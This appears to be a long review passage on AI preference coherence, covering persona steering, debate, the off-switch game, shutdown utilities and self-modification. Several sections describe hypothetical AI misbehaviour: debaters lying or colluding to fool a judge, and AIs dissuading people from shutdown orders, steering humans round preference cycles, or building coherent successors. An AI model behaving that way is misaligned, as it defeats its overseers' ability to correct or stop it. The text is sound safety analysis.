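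Even so, more than a quarter of these prompts would succeed. The reported figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same tests to choose the best settings. None of the models was a leading commercial system or used step-by-step reasoning, and AI models played the users in most of the conversations.

Developers can also intervene before or during training. Lu and colleagues describe a 2025 paper, *Persona Vectors*, that found similar directions for single traits such as sycophancy and used them to detect changes during fine-tuning. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, developers could also use such directions to flag suspicious data before training on it. Marks and colleagues recommend adding examples of well-behaved AIs to the training data, so that the model has better characters to draw on.

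The main objection is that a stable character can be a bad one. If fine-tuning on insecure code has made the Assistant itself malicious, keeping the model close to that persona could preserve the malice. Lu and colleagues accept that developers must build a good persona as well as stabilise it. Someone with access to a model's activations can also make it less safe as well as safer. When Gilg and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations along their preference direction, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%.

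### Model, persona or conversation

Whether an AI that switches personas violates the axioms depends on what counts as the agent. Marks and colleagues contrast two views of the underlying model. It may be an alien creature, nicknamed the shoggoth, that plays the Assistant to further its own aims, or it may be more like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own.

If the shoggoth picture were right, the axioms should apply to the creature behind the personas. The personas' conflicting preferences would be a performance, like an actor playing a miser one night and a spendthrift the next, and keeping the creature in one role would not change its real aims.

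Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences shared by all of Gemma's personas but found no clear sign of any. When a probe trained on one persona made errors about another, those errors leaned towards the persona it was trained on, and not especially towards the Assistant. This is weak evidence against a hidden agent, because a simple probe could miss one and a larger model might differ.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) tested a more limited sense in which the model might be separate from its default character. The researchers trained Qwen 3 on about 20,000 invented documents claiming that Qwen holds some false belief, while making clear that the belief is false. If the model only predicts what Qwen would say, it should state the false belief when told it is Qwen, but not when told it is Claude. A model that was the character, and had its values, should give the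 true answer in both cases.

Qwen usually repeated harmless errors more often when told that it was Qwen, but it was much less likely to repeat errors that could hurt the user. Putting the documents in the prompt instead of training on them had no such effect. The researchers had expected stronger signs of prediction and concluded that the model is mostly well described as just being its persona. Their test may also have measured obedience, because telling the model it is Qwen could work as an instruction to act like Qwen.

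If that conclusion holds more widely, the persona is the natural place to look for a utility function. Gilg and colleagues argue that if having morally relevant interests requires broadly consistent preferences, personas are likelier to have such interests than models. The Assistant could also come to shape the model as a whole, a possibility that *what would it mean if assistants are privileged* calls persona dominance. The distinction between model and persona would then matter less.

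The conversation is a poor candidate for the unit that has consistent preferences, because a few messages can move a model from one persona to another and back. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of illegal financial information, and it answered unethical questions freely. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it had returned to the Assistant's usual range and refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport.

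Safety depends on what the whole system does. The company with the backups loses its money even though neither persona violates an axiom, and an operator who presses a shutdown button needs whichever persona is active to obey. A guarantee of shutdown therefore requires both a proof that the Assistant will shut down and a limit on how often another persona is in control.

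## Do debate and other game-based oversight methods work with incoherent players?

Debate depends more on a consistent judge than on coherent debaters. A game can have an equilibrium even if its players have incomplete or cyclic preferences, but violations of independence or continuity can leave it without one. Debaters can be dishonest in equilibrium if the judge's verdicts are cyclic or depend on wording. In an assistance game, an AI has a reason to defer to a person only if her judgment is reliable enough compared with its own.

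### What the argument for debate claims

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to play a game:

1. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

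The central claim of "AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al., 2018) is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, Irving et al. hope that both debaters tell the truth in every equilibrium, because a liar would expect its opponent to expose it.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge asking two debaters where to go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to compare the two destinations named. If she can rank any two, the debater who answers first can win only by naming the best destination, because otherwise its opponent would name a better one.

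Irving and colleagues also prove that, with enough statements, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE if the judge is idealised as a fast algorithm that answers yes or no. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is counting the primes up to a billion. A debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves is wrong too, so the opponent picks that half and the debater splits it again. After about 30 rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

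The argument for debate assumes that the debaters want only to win and that the judge's verdict doesn't depend on wording. The debaters must also find the best available arguments and be about equally strong, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. The judge's verdicts on pairs of answers must also fit a single ranking, with the right answer at the top.

### When a game has no equilibrium

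In the standard definition, which *Nash without Numbers* (2026) sets out, each player's strategy in an equilibrium is a best reply to the others' strategies. Players may randomise, and they value a random strategy at its expected utility. John Nash proved that every finite game then has at least one equilibrium. *Projective Expected Utility* (2008) lists the steps of his proof, which require three things of each player:

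- There is always at least one best reply.
- If two strategies are both best replies, so is any mixture of them.
- If a strategy is a best reply to play that gets closer and closer to some point, it is also a best reply at that point.

Completeness and transitivity help with the first requirement but aren't essential. *Equilibrium with non-convex preferences* (2025) credits Andreu Mas-Colell with proving in 1974 that a market can have equilibrium prices, which balance supply and demand, even if the traders' preferences are neither complete nor transitive. Wayne Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein extended the result in 1975. These proofs still need continuity and convexity. Convexity roughly means that if a player prefers each of two options to a third, it also prefers any mixture of the two to the third.

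A player with cyclic preferences can still settle on a random mix of options. An agent that prefers coding to email, email to tidying and tidying to coding has no favourite task. But there might be no option it prefers to a lottery that gives each task a one-in-three chance, since it prefers each task to one of the other two and likes it less than the remaining one.

Incomplete preferences give a game more equilibria, which makes behaviour harder to predict. Suppose we fill the gaps in a player's preferences in any way. Whenever the original player would prefer to change its strategy, the new one would too. Every equilibrium of the new game is therefore also an equilibrium of the original, and different ways of filling the gaps can add different equilibria to the original game.

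Suppose a debater cares about winning and about agreeing with the judge, and prefers one strategy to another only if it does better on both counts. Honesty gives it a 60% chance of winning but means disagreeing with the judge, while flattery gives it a 40% chance and means agreeing with her. A debater that cared only about winning would be honest, but this one has a preferential gap between the two strategies, so either could be part of an equilibrium.

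Violating independence can be more damaging. Consider a version of matching pennies in which two players each pick heads or tails. The opponent wins if the picks differ, and the matcher receives these payoffs:

| | Opponent picks heads | Opponent picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher picks heads | 8 | 0 |
| Matcher picks tails | 0 | 3 |

If the matcher maximises its average payoff, there is an equilibrium in which it picks heads half the time and the opponent picks heads three times in eleven. Now suppose the matcher dislikes uncertainty and values any gamble at its average payoff minus 0.4 times the standard deviation, like the cautious agent in the section on utility indifference. If the opponent picks heads 36% of the time, the matcher values heads and tails equally, at 1.34. But it values choosing between them by coin toss at only 1.22, because the toss adds uncertainty.

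No pair of strategies is stable, because this matcher never wants to randomise, whatever its opponent does. If it always picks heads, the opponent picks tails, so the matcher switches to tails and the opponent switches to heads.

In 1990, the economist Vincent Crawford published a counterexample showing that a game can lack an equilibrium when a player's preferences violate independence. As *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) explains, some of these preferences lead the player to choose without randomising, in a game where every equilibrium requires randomness. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) proves a general version for games with several kinds of payoff, where players who strictly dislike mixing randomise only between actions with identical expected payoffs. However, *Projective Expected Utility* describes a class of preferences that violate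 independence but still guarantee an equilibrium.

Crawford also proposed a fix, which *A solution concept for games with altruism and cooperation* (2013) describes. In an "equilibrium in beliefs", a player may make a definite choice as long as the others are unsure what it is. The matcher could pick heads while its opponent thought heads and tails equally likely. *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (2020) reports that such an equilibrium always exists for players who follow a version of prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's psychological model of choice.

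The repaired equilibrium can differ a lot from the ordinary one. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* discusses a similar game in which one match pays 4 and the other pays 1. The opponent chooses the side with the larger prize 20% of the time when the players maximise expected utility, but only about 5% of the time when they follow prospect theory. The repair also seems fragile in AI training, where an opponent plays the same model thousands of times and would detect if the model always picked heads.

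Violating continuity can destroy an equilibrium, even when the violation is only a tie-breaking rule. In matching pennies with a payoff of 1 for any match, suppose the matcher cares above all about matching but prefers heads when both sides are equally likely to match. If the opponent picks heads and tails equally often, the matcher always picks heads, so the opponent would do better by always picking tails. At any other frequency, the matcher always picks the likelier side, so the opponent would do better by always picking the other one.

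A small ordinary bonus for heads wouldn't cause this problem. If heads were worth an extra 0.01, the opponent could balance it by picking heads 49.5% of the time. The opponent can't balance a preference that only breaks ties, because any adjustment, however small, would outweigh it.

### How much coherence the debaters need

A debater that cares only about winning is coherent, so these failures are less of a threat to debate than they might seem. If it always prefers the strategy with the higher probability of winning, its preferences satisfy all four axioms, including independence. If the debaters take turns and see everything said so far, they don't need to randomise, because each can work out its best statement by reasoning backwards from the end of the debate.

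Independence matters again if the judge awards scores instead of naming a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest scores between −1 and 1, because a losing debater that cares only about the verdict might gamble on a misleading argument. Scores would discourage that gamble, but a debater could then dislike uncertainty in its score, as the cautious matcher does.

Debaters could also undermine the method if they share an aim besides winning. They may be copies of one model, and the game makes them compete only over the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who answer honestly and follow the rules could still use the transcript to disclose information they shouldn't. Rewarding both debaters for apparent honesty would make collusion easier, and Irving and colleagues warn that the two could then tell consistent lies.

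An incoherent opponent does not harm an honest debater. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that earlier proofs about debate require the honest side to succeed against every possible opponent, including those that have cyclic preferences or change persona halfway through. An incoherent critic is a problem, however, because if it fails to challenge a lie, the judge may never hear the rebuttal.

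Training can produce such a critic even if both debaters start out competent. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, so one of them can again win by lying. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents this, but Irving and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees stable training.

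### What an inconsistent judge does to honesty

The PSPACE theorem applies to judges chosen to suit the problem, so it gives no guarantee for an arbitrary judge. If the judge is inconsistent, optimal debaters will argue whatever persuades her, which may not be the truth.

Suppose the judge in the vacation debate prefers Bali to Alaska, Alaska to Hawaii, and Hawaii to Bali. The debater who answers first always loses, because the other can name a place the judge likes better. If they answer simultaneously, the equilibrium is to name each place a third of the time, as in Nash learning.

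A cycle in verdicts on a factual question can make lying profitable. Suppose the debaters can give the true answer or either of two false ones, and the judge decides as follows:

| Contest | Chance that the first answer wins |
|---|---|
| Truth against lie 1 | 90% |
| Lie 1 against lie 2 | 90% |
| Lie 2 against truth | 60% |

The judge only slightly favours lie 2 over the truth. Yet in equilibrium, each debater tells the truth in 44% of debates, lie 2 in 44% and lie 1 in 11%. Each answer's share is proportional to how strongly the judge favours one of the other two answers over the other.

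A consistent judge isn't necessarily better. If this judge also preferred lie 2 to lie 1, her preferences would no longer form a cycle, but both debaters would always give lie 2. The honesty result requires a judge who ranks the true answer first, which transitivity alone doesn't guarantee.

If a judge's verdict depends on wording, debaters have an incentive to optimise their wording as well as the truth of their arguments. Suppose each rewording of a false argument has an independent 10% chance of persuading the judge. A debater that can test 20 versions on an accurate model of the judge has an 88% chance of finding at least one that persuades her.

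*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) isolates the effect of style on a judge's verdict by varying the style of a debater's turn while keeping its evidence, claims and conclusion fixed. As its title indicates, the paper concludes that cognitive biases compromise debate.

Debate can also correct framing effects, because an opponent can reword a misleading description, as Tversky and Kahneman did when they showed students the combined gambles. Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to try to influence the judge's biases. They argue that this would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

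"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate with a perfectly consistent judge, an image classifier that always gave the same verdict on the same pixels. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge couldn't see the image and learned about it one pixel at a time.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, with random pixels | After debate | After debate, if the liar could change its claim |
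|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Debate helped most when the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. When the liar won, it exploited the judge's systematic weaknesses, for example by presenting a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This 2018 experiment shows that debate can make an error-prone judge more accurate, but it didn't test an inconsistent judge.

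More recent experiments mostly use language models as both debaters and judges. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues saw some positive signs in these experiments that debate makes judgments more accurate on standard datasets. But language models have their own inconsistencies, such as often picking an answer because of its position.

Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving better judges more weight, and training people to judge. A majority vote reduces random errors, but three judges with consistent preferences can still produce a Condorcet cycle. Developers can ask a judge for her opinion after every statement. If her opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end of the debate, the method isn't working.

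### Prover-estimator debate

Even with a perfect judge, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces that are too hard for its opponent to check. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that it isn't prime. The dishonest one says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but finding out which would require factoring the number, and no known method can do that fast enough.

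The original theory avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a manageable number of steps, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol that avoids this requirement:

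1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. Alice gains if she correctly identified the direction of Bob's errors, and loses if she got it wrong.

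Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges, he can give each range a 10% chance of containing one. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't point to a range where his estimate is badly wrong.

An honest Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend too precisely on any of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it is stable with ρ = 4. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but protects against obfuscation.

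Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium where she commits to a strategy and Bob then replies to it. The conditions are demanding. If ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels, the guarantee that more than 95% of answers are correct requires that at most 1 question in 25,600 lack a stable argument, and that at most the same proportion lack one that Alice can prove. Each debater must also be able to gain less than 1/25,600 by changing strategy, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. A slightly incoherent debater could easily fail to meet the theorem's conditions, though debate might still work under looser ones.

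The payoffs in this protocol are graded, so attitudes to uncertainty matter. With the same ρ and number of levels, an honest Alice can guarantee an average payoff of only 1/256, but she can gain or lose up to 1 in the last round alone. If she valued gambles as the cautious matcher does, she might call all of Bob's probabilities about right, so that she could neither gain nor lose in those rounds. Ordinary training rewards a higher average payoff, so this problem would arise only if training failed to make her maximise that average.

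The proof also treats human judgment as an oracle, which gives one fixed answer to each question. A person who judges the last claim differently when Alice rewords it isn't such an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard stability as a natural requirement when human judgments are fuzzy, but stability limits only how much errors in the subclaims affect the conclusion. Alice can still choose the wording that the person is most likely to accept.

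### The off-switch game with an unreliable person

An assistance game has no opponents, because the AI and the person share a goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses such a game to model when an AI would let a person switch it off. The AI has a plan but is unsure how good the plan is for her. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

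Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI defers and she makes the right decision with probability r, the value is

0.6 × r × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 10 = 10r − 4

The first term covers good plans that she allows, and the second covers bad plans that she fails to stop.

| Chance that she is right | Value of deferring | What the AI prefers |
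|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | Deferring |
| 80% | 4 | Deferring |
| 60% | 2 | Neither |
| 50% | 1 | Acting at once |

Deferring is better only if r is more than 0.6, which is also the probability that the plan is good. The threshold for r equals that probability whenever the possible gain and loss are equal and the plan is more likely to be good than bad. An AI that became 95% sure of its plan would therefore defer only to someone who was right more than 95% of the time. So this arrangement tends to become less safe as the AI learns, unless people's judgment is nearly perfect.

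Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it strictly prefers to defer if it thinks the plan might be either good or bad. They also prove that if the AI is certain what the person wants, deferring is optimal only if she is perfectly rational. They compare an unreliable person to a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have access to an off switch.

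In their model of an unreliable person, the probability that she lets a plan worth U go ahead is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here a larger β means more noise, whereas in the Boltzmann formula it means less. If β is 20, she is right 62% of the time when the stakes are 10, 73% when they are 20 and more than 99% when they are 100. This makes deference look safest when the stakes are highest, which may be too optimistic. Framing effects don't necessarily shrink as the stakes rise, since they appeared even in choices between cancer treatments.

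An AI can also learn from someone without deferring to her. If she were right only 20% of the time, letting her decide would be worth −2. Asking for her opinion and doing the opposite would be worth 4, because the opposite would be right 80% of the time. An AI that knew she was strongly biased might therefore consult her often and still prevent her from using the switch.

If the human has cyclic preferences and the AI can propose several plans, the AI could lead her round the cycle, as in a money pump. She would approve every change and keep full control of the off switch, but end up where she started. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes a "corporate" strategy in which the AI proposes whatever she is most likely to accept, which suits a company that charges per message. Because her preferences are cyclic, such an AI would always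 have another proposal she is likely to accept.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance designers have to find between an AI so certain that it resists a person it believes is irrational and one so uncertain that it keeps asking and becomes inefficient. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* criticises the 2017 analysis for unrealistically modelling an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. It also adds a small penalty for each message. An AI that is certain what the person wants then never defers to her, even if she is perfectly rational, because it would learn nothing from her answer.

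### Why assistance may need incomplete preferences

When people have to choose between options they can't compare, they look unreliable to an AI, and it becomes less likely to defer to them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes letting people say that two options are incomparable. The AI then learns several utility functions and counts one plan as better than another only if it scores higher on all of them.

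The paper proves that no other action is then better than deferring to a rational person. This is weaker than its result for complete preferences, where deferring to a rational person is always optimal if the AI is uncertain. With several utility functions, the AI may be unable to compare deferring with acting immediately. The paper assumes that the AI then takes no action, so the AI's safety depends on that default.

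### Giving shutdown absolute priority

The same paper argues that shutdown requires a violation of continuity. Its requirements are that the AI shut down when ordered to, stay on when told to, and keep its preferences about tasks separate from its preferences about shutdown. Together these imply a utility function that adds a bonus for obedience to the value of the task. The behavior that earns the bonus has to depend on the order, so the AI's ranking changes with the order, as Turner's model of correction requires.

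No finite bonus for obedience guarantees that the AI will obey. If the bonus is 100 and ignoring an order would let the AI finish 11 more tasks worth 10 each, it would ignore the order, because 110 is more than 100. A larger finite bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus would make the AI useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 7, so it would value good and bad ways of doing its task equally.

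The paper's solution is a lexicographic utility, the same kind of two-number score that repaired utility indifference when continuity failed. The first number scores obedience, and the second scores the task and only breaks ties. A score of (1, 3) therefore beats (0, 1,000,000), but loses to (1, 7). This utility violates continuity because no number of completed tasks can offset disobedience.

Such priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. The paper gives the example of an AI that ranks "do not kill" above everything else and refuses to drive, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. The paper argues that shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

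That reply covers only part of the problem, because an AI is rarely certain that an order will take effect. If it compared its options by their probability of obedience, it would give up all its useful work to raise that probability from 99.9999% to 99.99991%. Designers could tell it to ignore differences below some threshold, but many small differences can add up to a large one, as they do for the coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar.

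The solution also assumes that the AI can't influence whether people order it to shut down. An AI with these priorities would obey the order, but it would score just as well on obedience if nobody gave the order, and it could then finish more tasks. It would therefore have a reason to talk people out of giving the order. The paper doesn't model decisions over time, and it acknowledges that an AI might accept a loss now so that it can manipulate its shutdown button later.

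## Will more capable systems stop violating the axioms?

More capable AI systems will probably commit fewer of the violations that cause visible losses, such as cycles in repeated trades. But no theorem shows that they will obey every axiom. Preferential gaps, full myopia and conflicts between personas can persist because they do the agent little harm by its own standards, though developers might train them away, perhaps by accident.

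### What greater coherence would repair and what it would undo

If an AI's preferences stopped forming cycles, designers could calculate how much compensation would make it indifferent to shutdown. If its preferences stopped changing with time, its plan on day 0 would be good evidence of what it would do on day 10.

Greater coherence would weaken other methods, because they rely on the AI violating an axiom. A POST agent must have preferential gaps, a fully myopic agent must be time-inconsistent, and giving shutdown absolute priority violates continuity. One of these methods could pass a developer's tests and then stop working as the AI became more coherent.

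*Contra “Strong Coherence”* expresses doubt that AIs will become fully coherent. One reader of the essay described two options this leaves developers. They could build the AI closest to what they want, even if it is incoherent, and hope it stays aligned as it becomes more coherent, or they could build a coherent AI whose aims are further from theirs. The reader thought the first option was risky and the second worse.

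More coherent AI systems wouldn't fix failures caused by people's incoherent preferences. A perfectly coherent AI trained on a rater's cyclic choices would still maximise scores that misrepresent her preferences.

### Does exploitation force agents to be coherent?

AI safety researchers have long argued that advanced AIs will be coherent because incoherent agents lose out:

1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have followed.
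2. Sufficiently advanced AIs won't follow such strategies.
3. Sufficiently advanced AIs will therefore maximise expected utility.

Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links the four axioms to a utility function, but it doesn't involve losses. Dutch book theorems show that an agent whose probabilities break the rules of probability can be offered a set of bets that it considers fair but that together lose it money whatever happens. These theorems constrain the agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that policies which avoid such losses maximise expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

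Money pumps come closest to supporting the first step, but they also need assumptions. Gustafsson's pumps against violations of transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. An agent with preferential gaps can avoid the pump against incompleteness by following a rule like Petersen's.

One reader replied with a short theorem. Let A(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation x to situation y, which is negative if the agent would demand payment. Suppose the agent never pays a positive total for a series of moves that returns it to where it started. If it would pay to move from x to y and from y to z, it must then demand payment to move from z back to x. Otherwise it would pay a positive total for the three moves and end up back at x.

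Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. This violates transitivity without forming a cycle. The agent would pay to swap C for B and B for A, but it would lose money only if it then swapped A for C, which its preferences never require. The theorem also assumes that the agent can put a price on every move and that its prices never change, so it doesn't cover preferential gaps or time inconsistency.

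By the end of the exchange, the two agreed that avoiding losses doesn't imply completeness. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or just left an assumption unstated. The reader also thought it was a larger problem that the argument doesn't show that an AI will have goals at all.

### Three routes to coherence

Even without a theorem, losses could push AIs towards coherence. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways this could happen: an agent might reform its own preferences, its makers might select or design for coherence, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones.

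In one of her examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. If the assistant prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change how it makes such decisions. Its maker and user have the same reason to change it, even if the assistant never notices the loss.

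Grace was replying to Rohin Shah's argument that coherence doesn't predict anything, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Even a creature twitching on the ground might want exactly that series of twitches. Grace answers that the pressure toward coherence depends on what happens inside the agent. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and it will probably drive off eventually.

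She also guesses that a creature reforming its preferences would probably settle on a single exchange rate. If it had neither insisted on nor refused trades of ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it might settle on twelve, which would close what looks like a preferential gap. If she is right, an agent that reformed its preferences might remove the gaps that a POST agent needs, even though nobody could exploit those gaps.

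However, Grace doubts that an incoherent agent must, by its own standards, want to become more coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It would swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, and both swaps seem fair to it. To an observer, the agent has lost a dollar, but its preferences also imply that $1 is as good as $2. They therefore give it as much reason to become less coherent as to become more coherent. People tend to resolve conflicts like this when they notice them, but an AI might not.

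Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made people coherent, and that they still persistently violate independence in choices like the one faced by the woman with the million dollars. This is only weak evidence about AI, because engineers can change a computer program much faster than evolution changes a brain.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* suggests that it is unnatural for an intelligent system to have a single fixed utility function. In people and other animals, values such as fear, play and friendship influence decisions more in some contexts than in others. The essay, which describes itself as low-confidence speculation, predicts that training will produce AIs of the same kind. One commenter thought that such an AI would resolve the conflicts it noticed among its values but wouldn't turn itself into a utility maximiser,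 because doing so would go against those values.

Another commenter replied that it might still build a separate AI that was one. The essay's writer doubted that anyone knows how to design such a system deliberately. The commenter answered that any mind could be placed inside a loop that scores plans against a fixed goal, which would be inefficient at first but would improve. If so, a safety method that relied on an AI's incoherence could fail if the AI built a coherent successor, even if the AI itself never changed.

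### What happens when an agent can rewrite itself

A fully rational agent has no reason to damage its own goals. Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this in 2016 for an agent that always picks the best action, foresees the effects of rewriting itself, and judges those effects by its current utility function. The option to rewrite itself does not make this agent worse off, because its later policies do as well as its first one would have.

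Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when the agent is imperfect. They found that the result depends on the kind of imperfection. If the agent's choices can be worse than the best available by up to ε, then by step t its expected loss can reach

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

Here γ is the agent's discount factor, and 1/(1 − γ) is the most the agent could gain from that point on if each step is worth at most 1.

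The loss can grow exponentially because the agent discounts its own future mistakes. With γ = 0.9, a rewrite that will lose 1.75 at step 50 counts as a loss of only 0.01 at step 1, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may accept it. An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong utilities or beliefs never accepts a rewrite that looks worse to it, so the possible loss stays the same.

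This table applies their formulas with γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01. The most the agent could lose is 10.

| Imperfection | Possible loss at step 1 | At step 50 | At step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly suboptimal choices | 0.01 | 1.75 | 10 |
| Slightly wrong utilities | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The loss from excessive impatience doesn't grow either, but it can be large from the start. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9. The agent is roughly indifferent between getting 1 in each of the next six or seven steps only and getting 1 in every step after those. If it takes the early rewards, it loses about 87 of a possible 100, measured with the right discount factor.

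These are worst cases, because Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. They don't claim that every such agent will perform this badly. They also assume exponential discounting, so even their impatient agents are time-consistent.

The results still weaken the idea that self-modification reliably leads to coherence. A capable agent that makes small errors could drift in any direction, and it drifts faster the more it discounts the future. With γ = 0.5, the possible loss reaches its maximum at step 9 instead of step 67. A short-sighted AI that could edit itself might therefore fail to preserve whatever made it safe, including its short-sightedness.

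### What language models lose, and how training changes them

Andrews proposes that developers measure how far a model's answers are from fitting any coherent set of beliefs or preferences, then train the model to reduce that distance. Developers don't need to label the right answers, because the test compares the model's answers only with each other.

For probabilities, the measure is the profit that a Dutch book guarantees. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that it won't. A bettor could charge the model 30 cents for a ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains, and 25 cents for one that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. The bettor collects 55 cents and pays out 50, whatever the weather. This profit gives a penalty of 0.05 for each dollar at stake, which falls to zero only when some consistent set of probabilities fits all the model's answers.

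For preferences, the model spends a budget at different prices. Suppose it has $10 each time and chooses as follows:

| Price of an apple | Price of an orange | What it buys | Cost of its other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1 | 4 apples and 2 oranges | $8 |
| $1 | $2 | 2 apples and 4 oranges | $8 |

In both choices, the model rejects a basket it could have bought with $2 to spare. If it always wants more fruit, no utility function explains both choices. The contradiction disappears only if we treat baskets that cost 80% or more of the budget as unaffordable, so the model scores 0.8 out of 1. A third test checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain how a model spreads money across investments that pay off in different circumstances.

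Andrews's paper summarises related studies but contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that training on these penalties works. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) built Dutch books against models with incoherent probabilities and money pumps against models with intransitive preferences. By contrast, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend on two goods at a time. Its average score on the budget test was above 0.997, better than people's in similar experiments, though such simple budgets give few opportunities for contradictions.

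In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns, then calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against those probabilities. They found substantial incoherence, and sets of events with more logical connections exposed more of it. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the incoherence tenfold.

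A model can also be incoherent over time, if its forecast today differs from the average forecast it expects to make after learning more. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) works out how much of the forecaster's wealth a bettor can then be certain of taking. If D is the largest gap between the two forecasts for any event, the share is

D / (1 + D)

If a model's forecast is 40% today but it predicts that tomorrow's forecast will average 65%, D is 0.25 and a bettor could take a fifth of the model's wealth. The forecasts might still be accurate, since the formula measures only whether they are consistent with each other.

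Language models don't usually own wealth, so the people who act on their forecasts bear the losses when those forecasts are incoherent. That gives developers a reason to make the models more coherent, even if the models lose nothing by being incoherent.

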